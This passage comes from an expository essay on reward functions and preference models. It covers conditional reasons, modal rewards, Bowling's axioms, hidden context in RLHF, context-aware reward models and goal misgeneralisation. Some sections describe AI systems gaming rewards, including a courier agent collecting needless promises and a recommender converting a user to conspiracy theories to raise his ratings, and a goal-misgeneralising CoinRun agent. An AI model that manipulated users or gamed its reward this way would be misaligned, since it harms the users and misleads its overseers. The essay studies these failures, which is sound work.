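| Apology owed | He lets the matter drop | −2 | Nothing owed |

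Without discounting, the courier's total reward is 0 if he keeps the promise, −5 if he breaks it and apologises, and −7 if he breaks it without apologising. Logicians call the duty to apologise a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when he has broken another duty. If a designer added a bonus of 6 to encourage apologies, breaking a promise and then apologising would bring a total reward of 1, so the courier would break promises in order to apologise.

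The machine must also treat a disabled reason differently from an outweighed one over time. The courier stays at home whether an icy road outweighs his reason to go or the sender's lie disables it, but he should apologize the next morning only if the sender was honest. If the state records only that he stayed at home, an apology earns the same reward in both cases, so the state must also record why he stayed.

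With three memory states for each promise, ten promises have 59,049 combinations. The designer can avoid listing them by running a separate copy of the machine for each sender, but the system still has to learn what to do in the combinations that come up. Some conditions need only a counter. If the courier has promised a shop between ten and twelve parcels a week, the state must include the number delivered so far. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds such a running total, so that a goal can be to keep it within a range.

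### What the agent could have done

Dancy counts "I am able to do it" among the enablers of a reason. If the only road to the recipient is flooded, the courier's promise gives him no reason to deliver today. An ordinary reward function often captures this without modification. Suppose delivery earns 1 and an evening at home earns 0.5. If no action leads to delivery, the reward of 1 has no effect, and the courier's best policy is to stay at home.

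It is harder when the agent's ability matters in its own right. Skalse and Abate give the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent need not ever return, so a reward for returning would miss the point. They call tasks of this kind modal, because these tasks depend on what is possible as well as on what actually happens. An ordinary reward in their paper depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$. A modal reward also depends on the transition function $\tau$, the rule that gives the probability of each next state:

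$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$$

Their theorem has two parts. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The first part holds because fixing $\tau$ turns the modal reward into an ordinary one. The second is true by definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous when some ordinary reward matches its ranking in every environment. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether any tasks people care about are non-vacuous.

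The courier's promise gives one such condition, although neither Dancy nor Skalse and Abate make this connection. Suppose two towns have the same streets, but the road to the recipient is open in one and flooded beyond the first bend in the other. In both towns the courier stays at home all day without checking the road. The next morning he can apologise, which takes a little time, or say nothing. If inability removes the reason to deliver, he owes an apology only where the road was open.

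Staying at home and then apologising is the same sequence of states and actions in both towns, and so is staying at home and saying nothing. An ordinary reward therefore gives each sequence the same return in both towns. It must rank apologising and silence in the same order in both, although the correct order differs between them.

The designer can repair this by adding "the road was open" to the state. But someone then has to work out for each town whether the courier could have delivered. For the instruction about returning to the start, they must list every state from which a return is possible. Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is meant to let designers specify tasks for environments they don't know. They add that a method requiring a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. That seems too strict, because some reinforcement learning systems learn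 such a model as they go and could use it to estimate what was possible. Skalse and Abate themselves cite algorithms for particular modal tasks, including ones that train agents to avoid side effects.

They also give a practical reason to want modal tasks. If a simulator underestimates how easily a van skids, a courier trained only to avoid crashes may drive too close to the river. One trained to avoid places from which a crash is likely has a larger margin for error. Abel and colleagues found a similar dependence on the environment in some non-modal tasks, which have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

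A larger state can't help if the condition concerns what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. Suppose the firm wants a courier who would refuse a bribe, but nobody ever offers him one. He and a courier who would accept a bribe go through the same states and actions, so they get the same return under every reward function. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

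### What else was on offer

A choice can also be conditional on which options are available. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) discusses a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the wines cost 20, 30 and 40, he orders the one for 30. If the restaurant adds a wine for 50, he orders the one for 40. No fixed score for each wine can represent this, since the wine for 30 would have to score above the wine for 40 on the first list and below it on the second.

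A reward function can represent the guest's preference for the second most expensive wine if the state includes the wine list. The list is in front of him, so unlike in the flooded road example, nobody has to trace the consequences of his actions. Scoring each wine separately on every list would still be laborious, since ten wines make 1,023 possible lists, and it would leave the reward undefined for any list with an eleventh wine. If the designer describes each wine by its price rank, one rule covers every list by giving 1 to the second most expensive wine and 0 to the rest.

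Redescribing the options saves space, and the chosen description also determines how the reward extends to new lists. But redescription can make it too easy to fit a reward. If the designer may use any description, some reward will fit whatever the guest orders, as with Broome's Maurice.

The economist Amartya Sen compared two ways of modelling choices that depend on more than their outcomes. The first includes the extra concern in the description of each outcome and then ranks the outcomes. The second removes the options that a norm forbids and then picks the best of the rest. Both can produce the same choices, but Sen, as Hedges and colleagues quote him, calls the ranking in the first method "a devised construction" that need not be plausible as a preference. A person who follows a strict rule may get an outcome that he doesn't desire in any sense.

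Suppose the courier can earn 100 by an honest delivery or 150 by selling the parcel. On Sen's first method, the designer subtracts enough from the value of "150 by theft" that the honest delivery scores higher. On the second, the courier removes the sale from his options and takes the 100. The second describes his reasoning better, but Hedges and colleagues point out that it can't represent less absolute rules. One of their agents ignores dishonest options unless one pays more than some threshold. A courier with a threshold of 200 would take the honest 100 over a dishonest 150 but accept a dishonest 250.

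They propose describing a goal as a function that takes the whole decision problem, including which action leads to which outcome, and returns the set of acceptable outcomes. "Order the second most expensive wine" can then be a single rule. A designer who needs only the right choices can redescribe the options instead, but has to redo the description whenever the norm changes.

### Conditions the agent can bring about

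The courier can also decide whether to make a promise. Suppose he gets a reward of $K$ for keeping a promise to an honest sender and a penalty of $B$ for breaking it. Delivering takes an effort of $c$. If he makes no promise, he stays at home and gets 0.

Once he has promised, keeping the promise gives $K - c$ and breaking it gives $-B$, so he should keep it whenever $K + B > c$. With an effort of 0.5, each of the following couriers keeps every promise he makes:

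| Reward for keeping, $K$ | Penalty for breaking, $B$ | Value of having made a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The courier in the top row has an incentive to collect promises. He would offer to deliver parcels that nobody needs delivered, just to earn 1.5 each time. With the rewards in the middle row, he would refuse to promise anything. Only in the bottom row does the reward leave him indifferent. In general, he is neutral about a condition if the best expected return he can get after it arises is the same as the best he can get if it doesn't:

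$$V^*(\text{promise}) = V^*(\text{no promise})$$

In this example, with some penalty for breaking promises, neutrality requires that the reward for keeping a promise exactly offset the effort, so $K = c$.

This condition is hard to meet because effort varies. If $K$ stays at 0.5 but a delivery next door takes an effort of only 0.1, promising it is worth 0.4, so the courier will look for such promises to make. If a delivery across town takes 0.9, he will avoid promising it, though he would still keep the promise once made. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that an emergency will rightly stop him from delivering. Even if $K$ equals the effort, the penalty of 1 for breaking a promise gives each promise an expected value of −0.1. The designer could remove the penalty for justified breaches, but the reward would then no longer reflect any loss from breaking the promise. Raising $K$ to about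 0.61 instead would make the promise neutral again, but only while the chance of an emergency stays the same.

The sender's lie raises the same problem. A courier who faces only penalties gains 0.5 if the sender turns out to have lied, so he has an incentive to look for lies or even provoke them. A courier who earns 2 for every promise he keeps would lose 1.5, so he would rather not ask whether the sender lied. When $K = c$, the courier has no incentive either to look for lies or to avoid discovering them.

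A larger state wouldn't change any of this, since the state already records the promise and whether the sender was honest. The rule "If you promised, deliver" covers what the courier should do once he has promised, not how many promises he should make. But a reward for kept promises gives him a reason to make and keep more of them. Neutrality removes only this incentive, so the designer can still separately reward the reassurance that a promise would give an anxious sender.

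Some conditions do give the agent a reason to stop them from arising. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, asks when a duty to end a harm implies a duty to prevent it. If villagers need rescuing after a dam bursts, cracks in the dam are already a reason to repair it. But "slow down when children are nearby" doesn't give a car a reason to keep children away. Muskalla proposes three conditions that are together sufficient for a preventive duty:

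- The earlier event (the cracks) would actually cause the later one (the danger to the villagers).
- The preventive action (the repair) would stop the later event from happening.
- The original duty (the rescue) aims to stop the later event from persisting.

The car fails the last condition, since slowing down doesn't aim to make the children leave.

Muskalla calls the last condition "somewhat handwavy", and his formal test for it gives the wrong result for promises, a case he doesn't discuss. The test checks whether performing the duty would in fact end the state that gave rise to it. Delivering the parcel ends the state of having an outstanding promise. The sender's request would cause that state, and refusing the request would prevent it. The case therefore passes all three tests, which gives the courier a duty to refuse requests for promises. Muskalla's informal wording avoids this conclusion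 because the point of delivering a parcel isn't to be rid of the promise.

### Whose standard should judge?

One condition an agent may influence is the standard by which someone judges it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates the first such item at −100. If it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each later one at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over more than two steps is to convert him, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection.

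Including Bob's current outlook in the state lets the system track which standard he holds now, but it doesn't settle whether his old or new standard should be used to judge an action that changes his mind. If the system always uses his initial standard, it will leave him alone when he starts out sceptical. When he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep feeding him theories, even if he were to change his mind.

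Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard. Every one either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. They also show that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a tutor gets a reluctant pupil to practise the piano until she loves it, and her ratings change exactly as Bob's do. Many people would judge the tutor's influence by the pupil's later standard, so the states and rewards can't determine which standard should count. Once a designer chooses one, the problem becomes an ordinary reward-maximising task, but the choice has to come from outside the formalism.

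### Which axioms each failure breaks

Bowling and colleagues show more exactly when these failures occur. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from event to event, can represent a goal as they define it if and only if the goal's ranking of histories satisfies five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The ranking compares every pair of options | Ranking outcomes only where the old and new Bob agree |
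| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Maurice's holidays, before redescription |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Earning as much as possible subject to a limit on an average |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | A catastrophe that no benefit can outweigh |
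| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 | The promise to the two tea shops |

Bowling and colleagues introduced the last axiom. If $t$ is an event, $A$ and $B$ are possible futures, and $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, the axiom amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

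where $u$ is the value of a history. Since $\gamma(t)$ can't be negative, an earlier event can weaken the preference between two futures or remove it, but never reverse it. Leaving Assam at the first shop makes Darjeeling better at the second, and leaving Darjeeling makes Assam better. Whichever tea ranks higher at the second shop to begin with, one of these events reverses the order. Recording the first delivery in the state restores the axiom, because the record then becomes part of the future that the ranking compares.

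Without this axiom, the other four still guarantee a form of reward. The designer can define the reward for each new event as the change it makes to the value of the whole history so far. But computing this reward generally requires remembering the entire past. The 2026 paper *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* offers a compromise by ranking plans together with a record updated at each step. Under one of its axioms, one plan is at least as good as another now if its continuation is at least as good in every possible next state, given the updated record.

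Independence fails when a limit applies to an average. Suppose the firm wants the courier to earn as much as possible while his average customer rating stays at 0 or above. Schedule A earns 1 with a rating of 0, and schedule B earns 2 with a rating of −1, so A is better because B breaks the limit. A third schedule earns 0 with a rating of 1. An equal mixture of A and the third schedule earns 0.5 on average, and an equal mixture of B and the third schedule earns 1. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form and show that such limits can also break continuity.

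*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers in strict order of priority, like the ranked values in the system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. If the firm regards even the smallest chance of delivering a bomb as worse than any safe outcome, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else. The list doesn't help with the tea, because the paper also assumes that past events don't change the ranking of futures (except for events after which nothing matters). Adding more numbers to the list therefore can't replace a memory of past events.

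The flooded road conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, because the courier's history is the same in both towns. It doesn't break any of the five axioms. The unoffered bribe conflicts with another of their assumptions, that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. The restaurant guest has no single ranking of wines to test unless the description includes the wine list.

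The courier who collects promises satisfies every axiom, because his ranking comes from a Markov reward. A designer who checked only the axioms would find nothing wrong with him, even if he kept promising people parcels they didn't want.

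## What does a preference model learn when the conditions are missing from its data?

A designer who writes a reward by hand decides which conditions to include, but a preference model has to learn them from people's choices between answers. Those choices often depend on circumstances that nobody writes down. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, explain the difficulty with a distinction from Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if the person who makes it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise.

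Pitis and colleagues think that many annotation tasks, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question on where the user lives. A model trained on such judgments may learn the annotators' assumptions along with their preferences. Annotators choosing between two answers sometimes agree only about 65% of the time, and differing assumptions are one plausible cause.

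Sen's distinction applies to overall judgments and Dancy's holism to single reasons, and Pitis and colleagues don't connect the two. A judgment can be non-basic even if every reason behind it is constant, because a new circumstance may bring in a stronger reason on the other side.

### Patients, clinicians and an unrecorded role

Suppose a developer collects comparisons for a medical chatbot. One prompt asks what atrial fibrillation is, and raters choose between a plain explanation and a technical one. Patients make up 80% of the raters, and they all choose the plain explanation. The other 20% are clinicians, who all choose the technical one. The data include the question and the choices but not the raters' roles.

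Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. It affects people's judgments but isn't among the preference model's inputs. Since people choose the plain answer 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the difference $d$ between the two scores satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = 0.8, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

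in favour of the plain answer. More comparisons would make this number more precise, but they wouldn't reveal that there are two groups. The model would learn the same 1.39 from a single group of raters who each waver and choose the plain answer four times in five. The score seems to describe a moderately strong preference for plain explanations, which none of these raters has.

If the developer had recorded the roles, the preference model could score the plain answer higher for patients and the technical answer higher for clinicians, as long as the role changed the difference between the two scores.

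Suppose the plain answer is worth 1 more than the technical one to a patient, and the technical answer is worth 10 more than the plain one to a clinician. On average, the plain answer gains 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the technical answer gains 0.2 × 10 = 2. The technical answer's expected value is 1.2 higher, but the plain answer has the higher learned score.

The preference model also fails if a hospital buys the chatbot and 80% of its users are clinicians, because it still favours the plain answer, which is wrong for clinicians. This would happen even if the stakes were the same for both groups and the plain answer was therefore better on average for the original raters.

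### What the training averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about how preference models combine hidden contexts. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$, averaged over everything the data leave out. The Borda count of $a$ is its average success against all the answers in the set $A$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

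The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. According to the theorem, Bradley-Terry training gives one answer a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to be compared, and a model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a penalty on large scores, since otherwise the score of an answer that everyone prefers would grow without limit.

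We can see why the theorem holds by looking at where training stops. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to any score $\hat{u}(a)$ makes no difference, which requires

$$\sum_{b} p(a,b) = \sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(b))}} + k\,\hat{u}(a)$$

where the constant $k$ reflects the size of the penalty, and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side is the number of wins the answer has in the data, and the first term on the right is the number the model predicts. Both terms on the right increase with $\hat{u}(a)$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

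The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are more. Suppose the developer also generates four sloppy technical answers. Everyone prefers the careful technical answer to the sloppy ones, but patients rank the plain answer first and clinicians rank it last.

| Average wins | Plain answer | Careful technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 0.8 | 0.2 |
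| Against the four sloppy answers | 3.2 | 4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The technical answer now gets the higher score, although 80% of raters prefer the plain one. If the developer removes the sloppy answers, the plain answer comes first again. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included, even though their inclusion is no reason to prefer either one.

Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the clinicians like the plain answer better than the sloppy ones. If they say so, the plain answer gets 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 wins and comes first, but if they pretend to like it least, it drops to 4.0 and their favourite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive under the Borda rule.

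Real preference models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Developers usually compare only a few answers to each prompt, and a neural network carries over what it learns from one prompt to others. The theorem is best taken as describing what the training objective favours, and a particular model may differ.

### What comparisons can't reveal

The Borda count is easier to compare with expected value when it is also seen as an average over hidden contexts. It averages the share of answers that a given answer beats in each context, while expected value averages the values themselves. A clinician's gain of 10 from a better answer affects the expected value ten times as much as a gain of 1, but it affects the Borda count only through the clinician's ranking.

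Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

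The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds independent random noise with the same distribution to each answer's value (with some technical restrictions on the noise). Momentary lapses of attention might work like this, but a rater's role doesn't, because it favours one answer at the expense of the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover expected value from comparisons alone. In the medical example, suppose clinicians gain only 1 from the technical answer instead of 10. They would still make the same choices, but the plain answer would now have the higher expected value, by 0.6. To find out which answer is better on average, the developer needs other information, such as ratings of how much each answer helped.

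Siththaranjan and colleagues don't always recommend expected value, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the chatbot can find out the user's role, it can give each group the answer that suits that group and doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of average.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values with probabilities attached, in place of a single score. In the simplest version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The predicted chance that people choose $a$ over $b$ is then

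$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that something outside the data affects how good the answer is.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher expected value than option 0.7 (0.9 against 0.7), but it has a lower Borda count (0.5 against 0.8) because it loses to most of the other options half the time. As the theorem predicts, the scores from ordinary training closely followed the Borda counts. The distributional model gave wide spreads to the options from 0.8 upwards, where the coin flip matters.

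Siththaranjan and colleagues then used a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers measured how much of the variation in value the distributional model could explain from the conversations. In the version with means and standard deviations, the share was 89% for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two together. The drop is a sign of hidden context, and a developer could notice it without knowing that raters had used two criteria. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each answer's range of values, their models became less likely to prefer harmful answers to safe ones, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

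But a wide spread doesn't identify the missing condition, because it could come from disagreement between patients and clinicians or from undecided raters. A chatbot given only the spread can be cautious with an answer, but it can't give patients the plain answer and clinicians the technical one.

### Supplying the missing context

Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The system first identifies the context and then judges which answer is better in that context. They show that the total error is no larger than the sum of two errors. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two answers, $c$ the actual context and $\hat{c}$ the context the system assumes. With hats marking the model's estimates,

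$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \;\leq\; |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

Suppose the user is a clinician, for whom the plain answer is worth 10 less than the technical one. The preference model would estimate this difference as −6 if given the role "clinician" and as 1 if given the role "patient". The system wrongly assumes the user is a patient, so its estimate is off by 11. Of that error, 4 comes from underestimating how much the role matters and 7 from assuming the wrong role. The inequality separates these two problems, which need different remedies, but it holds for any model, so it isn't evidence that supplying context helps.

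To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate pairs of contexts that reverse which of two answers is better. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The first is better for a student's nutrition project and the second for a business competition. A model that ignores the context picks the same answer both times, so its accuracy is 50%. Each context is either a short criterion or a scenario from which the model must infer what the user needs. People agreed with at least 95% of the labels in small samples of both kinds.

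Without the context, all the models scored between 49% and 53%. With it, they did much better:

| Model | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral preference model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| The Mistral model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The last row overstates the benefit of training, because the test examples came from the same process as the training examples. On a separate dataset where preferences also depend on context, the same training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

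Contexts that conflict with ordinary ideas of quality were much harder for the models. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to real chatbot comparisons, asking for bad examples and for poor answers to be rated higher. A model that followed it would usually disagree with the original human choices. The preference model UltraRM still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3%, so it followed the instruction more often than not, and the retrained Mistral model agreed with 51.8%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

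A system can sometimes infer a context that nobody has stated. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. The retrained model predicted these choices with 52.8% accuracy without the user's profile and 80.3% with it. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 of the user's choices, the accuracy was 76.2%. In the medical example, a few earlier choices might likewise reveal that a user is a clinician, but only if the developer records which choices came from the same person.

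### How much of a score ignores the prompt?

A preference model may also ignore a condition that appears in the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that a preference model had seen in training and replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the data. The difference between the two answers' scores stayed centred on its original value. This can happen because each pair usually appears with only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss by learning which answers people like without using the prompt.

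It is sometimes reasonable for a model's preference to stay the same when the prompt changes. If a question about heart disease is replaced with one about car repair, neither of the original answers is useful, and the model could reasonably still prefer the better-written one. Cases where the new prompt should reverse the preference are more informative.

Mao and colleagues split each score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both:

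$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Many splits are possible, so they need a rule for choosing one. Take a pair of answers and consider the prompts that might have led to them, weighted by how likely they are. The prompt-free difference $\Delta r_2$ is the number that, once subtracted, leaves the model indifferent between the two answers on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)}}\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

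Suppose a preference model favours the plain answer by 3 when the prompt mentions a patient and the technical answer by 1 when it mentions a clinician. If both prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free difference is the average, 1 in favour of the plain answer. Mentioning a patient adds 2 to that difference, and mentioning a clinician subtracts 2.

But if 80% of prompts mention patients, the prompt-free difference rises to about 2.5, even though the preference model is the same. Like Sher's weights, the prompt-free part depends on how common each circumstance is, so we can't read it as a reason that holds in every context.

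Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. At each step, they train on pairs whose prompt-free difference is small and postpone the others, because the model could do well on those without reading the prompt. With 300,000 public comparisons, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, from 72% to 82%.

Another of their experiments is closer to conditional reasons. They copied half of a dataset's comparisons, added an instruction to each copied prompt to be as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preferred answer to match. The instruction fully explains each reversal, so a model that takes it into account can fit the new comparisons without changing its other preferences. But a 1-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged dataset scored 46.4% on RewardBench, against 52.0% for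 one trained only on the original comparisons. The new method raised the score to 51.6%. Examples of reversals helped a lot in the work of Pitis and colleagues, but they evidently don't guarantee that a model learns the condition. A small model may learn a preference about length instead.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two parts may not suit every preference model, and they don't use the prompt-related part alone as a score. Another reason for caution is that a good preference model should have a large prompt-free preference against false statements if they make answers worse in almost every context.

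Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the influence of the prompt more directly. They train a second model to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the answer probably has little to do with the prompt, so they use the quality of the reconstruction as a signal when training the preference model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

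Their method needs an exception for harmful requests, because a refusal can look off-topic while a dangerous answer addresses the request directly. They therefore switch the signal off when it counts too strongly against the answer people preferred. In Dancy's terms, which they don't use, relevance is normally a reason in favour of an answer, but the harmfulness of the request may disable that reason. The signal also doesn't help with the example of the patients and clinicians, since both explanations are clearly about atrial fibrillation.

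### Principles and rubrics

A developer can also describe in words what the preference model should look for. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that receives a principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, along with the prompt and the answers. On 50 principles not used in training, it ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 82.5%. Three conventional preference models scored between 63% and 71%.

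Much of that accuracy doesn't depend on the principle. A version trained and tested without principles still got 67.4%, presumably because some answers were better by almost any standard. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, produced the reference rankings, so the high scores of those two partly reflect agreement with their own rankings. Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that two human checkers both accepted.

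Someone also has to supply the right principle. In a preliminary experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that language models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgments. They helped much more when the researchers kept only those that had led to correct judgments. But this selection required already knowing the correct judgments, so the experiment shows only that useful principles exist, not how to find them in a new case.

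*RubricBench* (2026) is designed to separate finding the criteria for a good answer from applying them. It compares judges that have no rubric (a list of such criteria), judges that write their own, and judges that receive one written by a person. If a judge does well only with the human rubric, its weakness is in finding the criteria. *PrincipleBench*, a test introduced in *RLBFF* (2025), uses human annotations about criteria such as repetition and missing information. Repetition is a fault in most contexts, so the test measures whether a judge can apply a named criterion more than whether it notices when the criterion should change.

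A judge may not follow the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations about health, with answers from two language models, Gemma and LLaMA. The researchers reversed the criterion in a rubric and left the conversation and the answer unchanged, so the judge should have reversed its verdict each time. It did so for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A stronger judge might do much better, but developers have good reason to test whether theirs responds to the rubric at all.

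Zhou and Li's *RMGAP* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 24 preference models. For each question, they wrote four answers in different styles and four prompts, each of which made a different answer the best one. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a chatty explanation suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A context-free score would pick the better of two answers 50% of the time and the best of four 25% of the time. The highest accuracies on these two tasks were 69.97% and 49.27%.

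So the models do use the prompt, but about half the time even the best of them fails to pick the right answer from four. Rewording the prompt without changing what it asks for also affected their judgments. The model with the highest accuracy on pairs gave the same ranking for all three wordings in only 58% of cases. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four answers at once, gave the same ranking for all three in 16%.

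These figures may understate what is now possible, because the 24 models were open and excluded the strongest proprietary systems of 2026. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and real users may express their needs less clearly. Zhou and Li leave open whether a preference model that does better on their test also produces a better-behaved chatbot.

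## Does ignoring conditions explain why trained systems misgeneralise?

Even a preference model that got every condition right might not produce a well-behaved chatbot, because a system can learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system stays competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for agents that meet a new kind of environment after training and still act capably, but get little reward because they appear to be pursuing something else. The definition covers an agent that dodges every obstacle on its way to the wrong place, but not one that gets stuck on the obstacles, because that agent has lost its competence.

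*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems that learn in other ways, and requires that the system could have pursued the intended goal in the new setting. The paper uses "goal" only to describe behaviour, so the system needn't represent a goal internally or want anything.

Critics of the term "misgeneralisation" complain that it suggests there is one natural way to generalise from the training data, when the system has only done something its programmers didn't want. Defenders reply that programmers call software wrong whenever it departs from what they had in mind. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates the critics' point. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the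 designers wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in the training favoured either.

Langosco and colleagues' definition also rules out a faulty reward as a cause of misgeneralisation. They use the term only for agents that score badly on their own training reward. If an agent does something unwanted and scores well, they call it reward misspecification. To leave the question of cause open, we can use "misgeneralisation" for any competent behaviour in a new context that serves a goal other than the intended one.

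### Where a condition can go missing

When a dispatch system sends a parcel for a sender who lied, the condition that the sender be honest could have gone missing in three places:

- The reward omits it, as when a preference model isn't told whether a patient or a clinician is asking.
- The reward includes it, but training never varied it, because every sender was honest.
- Training varied it, and the learner ignored it. Some senders lied and the system lost reward by serving them, but it still learned to deliver for everyone.

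Shah and colleagues draw a related distinction between incorrect feedback and correct feedback that fits several goals. They don't discuss reasons or their conditions.

The firm can detect an omission in the reward function by using it to score the delivery of the liar's parcel. If the delivery earns the full reward, the firm needs a new reward function. If it earns nothing, the firm should look at the training examples and the learner.

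### When the reward was right

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But a function that rewarded reaching the right-hand end would have given the same rewards on every training level, so it would have trained the same agent. A correct reward function helps only if training includes situations where its rewards differ from those of an incorrect one.

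Langosco and colleagues then kept the reward the same but put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. The agent went for the coin far more reliably in the new levels. This is strong evidence that the lack of variation in the coin's position caused the original failure, because nothing else had changed.

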